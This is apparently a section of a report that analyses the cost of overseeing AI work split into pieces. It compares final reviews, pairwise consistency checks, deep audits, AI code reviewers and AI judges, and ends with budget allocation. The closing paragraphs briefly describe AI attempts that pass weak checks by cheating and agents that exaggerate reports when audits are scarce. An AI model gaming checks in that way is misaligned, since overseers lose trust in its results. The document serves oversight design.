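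Bowkis and colleagues propose the method as future research, so it has no results yet. Condensed forms have worked in narrower settings. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, file length had little effect on specialised tools that analysed a compact map of the paths through a program, although general coding agents found more flaws overall. With the proof checker Lean, people also don't have to read most of a long proof, but no program can yet check in this way that a thousand safety studies support their conclusion.

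## How much of the saving each check gives back

Second reviewers, source lookups and new experiments all make it easier to judge a large whole, but overseers split tasks in order to spend less on checking. Suppose that checking the whole task directly costs *H*, and that the subtask checks on its *N* pieces cost *c* each. The saving from decomposition is *H* − *Nc*, and an added check gives back this share of it:

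cost of the added check / (*H* − *Nc*).

If the share given back reaches 100%, the overseer has put in as much effort as a direct check would have taken. The formula covers only checking. Splitting can also increase the tokens needed for the work itself, since agents with helpers often use two or three times as many.

### The price of reading a book

In the study by Wu and colleagues, raters spent 12 hours or more reading a book and over an hour on average summarising it, a total of at least 780 minutes. A task on one piece of the tree usually took 10 to 15 minutes, whether the rater wrote a summary or compared three pairs of the model's summaries. Reading and summarising a whole book therefore took about as long as 50 tasks on pieces. Adding one full reading for every 50 of these tasks would double the labelling time, and adding one for every 500 would increase it by 10%.

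For one book, checking every piece saves no labour. The figures above suggest an enormous saving because they compare a whole book with a single piece of it. Raters took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage at the bottom of the tree and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. At 4 minutes each, the 200 or so passages in a book would take 800 minutes, slightly more than reading and summarising the whole book. The two dozen or so merged summaries higher in the tree would add a few more hours.

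The saving came from having raters judge only a sample of pieces from many books. What the model learned from these generalized well to pieces nobody had judged. Models trained only on the opening section of each tree (the first ten to thirteen passages and the summary that merges them) did about as well on whole books as models trained on all parts of the tree.

An overseer who has to approve one particular contract or program can't rely on checking a sample of the pieces, because the rest would go unchecked. Splitting can still help, since two hundred people could check the passages in four minutes, and cheaper staff or a program could do some of the work. But *N* in the formula has to be the number of pieces somebody checks, and the saving disappears when *N* reaches *H*/*c*.

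### An illustrative task

Suppose a task would take 780 minutes to check directly and has 20 pieces, each of which takes 15 minutes to check. The subtask checks take 300 minutes in total, saving 480. Suppose also that 10% of tasks still contain a failure after these checks. The check times and detection rates in this table are illustrative.

| Added check | Average minutes per task | Share of saving given back | Detection rate | Minutes per failure caught |
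|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final review lasting 45 minutes | 45 | 9% | 50% | 900 |
| Comparison of all 190 pairs, half a minute each | 95 | 20% | 30% | About 3,170 |
| Deep audit of 5% of tasks | 39 | 8% | 90% | About 8,670 |

The final review takes 45 minutes per task and catches a failure in 5% of tasks (half of the 10% that have one), which comes to 900 minutes per failure caught. Assuming an audit takes as long as a direct check, 780 minutes, and catches a failure in 9% of the tasks it covers, auditing takes about 8,700 minutes per failure caught. Averaged over all tasks, auditing adds the least time of the three checks, but it takes by far the most time per failure caught because nine out of ten audits examine a task with nothing wrong. Using all three checks would give back 37% of the saving.

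Audits may take longer than assumed here. *SearchAuditor* (2026) examines failed attempts by AI search agents, and its records averaged about 65,100 tokens. At the speed of the raters in the book study, one record would take four and a half hours to read, and twenty would take 90 hours. An auditor can skim much of this, but if an audit took twice as long as a direct check, auditing 5% of tasks would give back 16% of the saving.

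Whether 900 minutes is worth spending depends on how much a missed failure costs. GitLab's *Agentic code reviews for $0.25 each* (2026) puts 15 minutes of a senior engineer's time at about $25, or $100 an hour. At that rate, if the subscription review misses a renewal that costs the company $10,000, the loss equals 6,000 minutes of work. Final review and pairwise comparison would then each be worth doing separately, but the failures caught by audits would not justify the time audits take. If a missed failure costs only $1,000, or 600 minutes of work, the failures caught would not justify the time spent on any of the three.

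### More pieces and many more pairs

The share of the saved time that pairwise comparison uses up depends heavily on the number of pieces. If the same task is cut into more pieces and each subtask check still takes 15 minutes, the number of pairs rises and the saving shrinks. If the task itself grows, and each extra piece adds 39 minutes to the direct check, the saving also grows, but more slowly than the number of pairs.

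| Pieces | Pairs | Same task, cut more finely: saving | Share given back | Larger task: saving | Share given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 630 minutes | 4% | 240 minutes | 9% |
| 20 | 190 | 480 minutes | 20% | 480 minutes | 20% |
| 30 | 435 | 330 minutes | 66% | 720 minutes | 30% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 30 minutes | Over 2,000% | 1,200 minutes | 51% |
| 100 | 4,950 | None | Not applicable | 2,400 minutes | 103% |

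Smaller pieces are usually quicker to check, so the left half of the table is pessimistic. But a checker has to read the instructions and learn the context for each piece, however small, which limits how far the checking time can fall.

Checking each piece against a shared reference, such as one list of definitions, dates and figures, avoids having to compare every pair of pieces. If each check takes 2 minutes, checking twenty pieces takes 40 minutes and gives back 8% of the saving. The share stays at 8% in the larger tasks because the checking time rises in proportion to the number of pieces. This method catches only conflicts with something on the list.

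Automation also helps, though people still have to deal with the false alarms. If a program compares all 190 pairs and wrongly flags 5% of them, a person who needs 3 minutes for each false alarm will spend just under half an hour on them, or 6% of the saving. If the program also finds the same 30% of failures as a person would, the time spent per failure caught falls from about 3,170 minutes to 950. With 100 pieces, however, there would be about 250 false alarms per task, which would take up 31% of the larger saving.

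### What AI reviewers charge

Published prices for AI code review in 2026 differ by a factor of up to 100. GitLab charges a flat $0.25 per review. Anthropic's service, which has several agents examine each pull request, costs $15 to $25 and takes 20 minutes per review on average, according to its documentation, *Code Review*. Anthropic's price rises with the size of the change, the complexity of the codebase and the number of suspected faults to verify. A team can have the service review the code again after every update, which multiplies the cost by the number of updates.

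At $100 an hour, the 480 minutes saved in the example are worth $800. Twenty reviews at $20 each would cost $400, half the saving, while twenty at GitLab's price would cost $5. These prices don't show how many faults each service finds. GitLab estimates that a person's 15-minute review costs as much as a review at the top of Anthropic's average price range, but GitLab sells a competing product, and a person may find different faults.

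Reviewing the whole may use far fewer tokens than reviewing every piece separately. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, ran four review agents and one repair agent on 465 AI-written pull requests, using three different models. Review took about 85% of the tokens. A change with twice as many lines used only about 25% to 51% more tokens in total, depending on the model. If that pattern held for larger changes, a change 20 times the size would cost 2.6 to 5.9 times as much, so a $20 review of one piece would become a review of all twenty for roughly $50 to $120. That would give back 7% to 15% of the saving, compared with 50% for twenty separate reviews.

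This is a rough extrapolation. The study compared different pull requests, rather than the same change reviewed both whole and in parts, and it didn't assess whether the agents' comments were correct. Reviewers also find a smaller share of the faults in longer documents, so part of the lower cost may come from less thorough review.

The structure of the product also affects how many tokens the review uses. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues scored the files in each change from 1 to 10 for how easy they would be to maintain. Reviewing a change to badly structured code used between 91,000 and 360,000 more tokens, depending on the model, than reviewing a typical change of the same size to well-structured code. The agents made no more comments on the badly structured code. The difference in tokens largely followed file length, with a median of 2,146 lines per file in the worst group and 128 in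 the best. A planner who asks workers for short, self-contained files may therefore reduce the tokens needed for the later review, although the study shows only an association.

A reviewer can also use far fewer tokens than the writer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, tested OpenAI's code reviewer on faults that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the tokens spent on writing the code, and extra tokens mostly reduced false alarms. Limiting the reviewer's tokens did more harm on AI-written code than on human-written code. Because the test used only known faults, it can't show what others the reviewer might find with more tokens.

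### False alarms, repeat reviews and waiting

Each reported fault takes somebody's time, whether or not it is real. Trębacz and colleagues give a rule for when a finding is worth reporting. Let *p* be the chance that it is correct, *S* the cost it saves if so, *V* the cost of verifying it and *F* the damage from a false alarm. The finding is worth reporting if

*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F* > 0.

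If a real finding saves 60 minutes, verification takes 10 and a false alarm wastes another 20, *p* has to be above 37.5%. Claude Opus 5's reports of conflicts in the Model Spec, of which 38% were right, would barely meet that threshold, and GPT-4o's reports of errors in financial documents, at 28%, would not. If a real finding saves 600 minutes, the threshold falls to about 5%. An overseer should therefore accept many more false alarms on work where a failure would have serious consequences.

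OpenAI chose to have its reviewer report fewer faults with more certainty, since people stop using a noisy tool. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. TechRadar's *Anthropic launches a new code review tool to check AI-generated content* reports that developers rejected less than 1% of the findings from Anthropic's service. The two figures are hard to compare, because a developer can ignore a comment without rejecting it or changing the code.

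Even accurate findings can take a lot of work. According to Anthropic's figures in the same article, the service found something in 84% of pull requests with at least 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 findings. At 10 minutes each, those would take a person 75 minutes, longer than the whole final review in the example.

Final review also creates hidden work of the same kind. Suppose the final reviewer in the example wrongly rejects 30% of sound work, close to the rate at which METR's maintainers turned down human-written changes, and each wrong rejection leads to an hour of needless changes. That adds an average of 16 minutes per task. All rejected work, rightly or wrongly rejected, also needs a second review, which adds another 14 minutes. The final review then takes about 76 minutes per task, gives back 16% of the saving instead of 9%, and uses about 1,510 minutes for each failure it catches.

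Anthropic's documentation suggests two ways for teams to limit the rework that reviews cause. A team can require the reviewer to cite the exact line of code behind each claim, which reduces the false findings that send work back to its author. It can also tell the reviewer to report only important faults after the first round, so that a one-line fix doesn't go through seven rounds of comments on style.

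Checks add waiting time as well as labour. If twenty people do the subtask checks in the example at the same time, they finish in 15 minutes. A final review can start only when the product is complete, so it raises the waiting time for checks from 15 minutes to an hour, although it gives back only 9% of the saving. Checkers can compare two pieces as soon as both exist, and auditors can read records after delivery without delaying anyone.

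Human reviewers are often already the bottleneck, and Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that many pull requests are skimmed instead of read closely. An automatic first review can shorten the queue. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) reports that the company's average time to merge a change fell by 58% after it introduced a review bot. There was no comparison group, so other changes may explain some of the improvement. OpenHands also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells coding agents.

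### What audits teach

Measuring audits by the time they take per failure caught leaves out the later failures they prevent. Suppose a company audits 5% of 6,000 tasks. The 300 audits take 234,000 minutes and find about 27 failures, which is about 8,670 minutes per failure caught. About five of the 27 share a cause that accounts for one-fifth of all failures, and changing one instruction removes it. The next 6,000 tasks then have 120 fewer failures, which lowers the figure to about 1,590 minutes per failure caught or prevented. After another 6,000 tasks it is about 880 minutes, slightly less than for the final review.

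The result depends on how many more tasks the company does. If it did only 600 more, it would prevent 12 failures, and each would still take 6,000 minutes to prevent. The overseer also has to be able to remove the cause, which is difficult if every failure has a different one.

Auditors may not agree on where a failure began. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) had 22 computer science students read complete records of failed work by AI agents. When two students separately read the same record, they blamed the same role in the team 66% of the time but the same step only 40% of the time. In 38% of cases, the steps they chose were more than 20 apart. An overseer can sometimes correct a worker's instructions without knowing the exact step, but the estimate of 880 minutes assumes the auditors diagnose the cause correctly.

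A language model can shorten the reading. In *SearchAuditor*, Claude Opus 4.6 marked the places where an agent might have gone wrong, and a person verified, corrected or discarded each suggestion. If this reduced an audit from 780 minutes to 195 and the detection rate from 90% to 70%, the auditing time per failure caught would fall to about 2,790 minutes. But Claude also received the correct answer, which an ordinary auditor doesn't have, and a person who looks mainly at marked passages may miss a new kind of fault. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a more cautious method, in which Claude drafted the labels but two people still reviewed each complete record. Their agreement was high, perhaps partly because Claude's draft guided both.

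Audits also measure failure rates, and an AI judge helps less with this than its accuracy suggests. The judge's mistakes distort the count, so people have to label some of the work to learn how often the judge accepts good and bad results. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) calculated how many human labels this takes compared with a random human audit of the same precision. On a large set of multiple-choice questions, only 6 of 56 pairings of a model with a judge needed fewer labels than the random audit, and the best needed about 31% fewer. On questions that included images, no pairing needed fewer.

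An accurate judge can still save nothing. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time, but using it would have required about four times as many human labels as a direct audit. When most answers are correct, a judge that accepts nearly everything will usually be right, but its verdicts are little help in estimating how many answers are wrong. Even a free judge would not help, because it would still require the extra human labels. The calculation also excludes the work of finding enough wrong answers to test the judge on, so real savings would be smaller.

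The error in the estimated accuracy also depends on how the overseer spreads the human labels. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by how confident the model was. With 200 labels, taking the same number from every group gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points, while taking them in proportion to group size reduced it to 2.5 points.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The times per failure in the example apply to each check used alone, and a second check has fewer failures left to find. If the final review has already caught half of the failures, and comparing all pairs by hand finds 30% of the rest, each further failure takes about 6,330 minutes to catch instead of 3,170. If each missed failure loses $10,000, equal to 6,000 minutes, the comparisons would be worth doing alone but not in addition to the final review.

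This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. The comparisons add nothing if they find only failures that the final review also finds, and are worth as much as before if they find only failures it misses. For repeated checking by AI verifiers, *VStress* (2026) recommends adding a check only if it supplies information that the earlier ones did not. In software, final review and consistency checks both expose interface mismatches, so the second check may add little. It should add more in long contracts, where a final reviewer can easily overlook a conflict between two clauses.

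Suppose an overseer has 100 tasks like the one in the example and is willing to spend 9,600 minutes on checks, about 20% of the time saved. Ten of the tasks contain failures.

| How the overseer spends the time | Minutes used | Failures caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 12 deep audits | 9,360 | 1.1 |
| Comparison of all pairs by hand in every task | 9,500 | 3.0 |
| Final review, automated comparisons and 3 deep audits | 9,690 | 6.6 |
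| Two separate final reviews of every task | 9,000 | 7.5 if their misses are unrelated, 5.0 if identical |

A second final review could beat the mixture only if it caught at least a third of what the first one misses, and that is far from certain if the two reviewers share blind spots. The mixture also has the advantage that its audits can gradually show how much the other two checks miss. The three audits in one batch show very little, but after a hundred batches the overseer would have 300.

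The overseer can catch more failures by checking the riskiest tasks first. Suppose 20 of the 100 tasks have a 30% chance of failure, the other 80 have a 5% chance, and there is time for only 53 final reviews. Choosing tasks at random would catch 2.7 failures on average, while reviewing the 20 risky tasks and then 33 of the others would catch 3.8.

*BudgetVerify* (2026) tested a similar idea on financial questions. A trained model, called a router, assigned each answer a low, middle or high level of checking. For all six models that wrote the answers, this balanced accuracy and cost better than using one level throughout. In some cases it matched or beat using the highest level on every answer, possibly because the strongest check sometimes changed correct answers. But a router can send a faulty answer to the lowest level, which is a reason to include low-risk work in the random audits.

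The same reasoning applies when developers use audits to train a model. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) considers a setting where some attempts pass a weak check by cheating, and the developer can use a stronger check only sometimes. It ranks groups of attempts by how much an audit would reduce the reward for cheating, divided by the number of labels the audit needs. A developer following this rule might audit a small group before a larger one with more cheating, because the small group needs fewer labels.

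Allocating the budget by failures caught per minute can leave too few audits to deter anyone. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) analyses self-interested agents who report their own type to an auditor and gain by exaggerating it. Every agent claims the highest type if the audit budget falls below a threshold that rises in proportion to the number of agents. A modest cut that crosses this threshold could therefore remove the deterrent entirely. An overseer who relies on deterrence should fund enough audits first, then divide the rest of the budget between final review and consistency checks.
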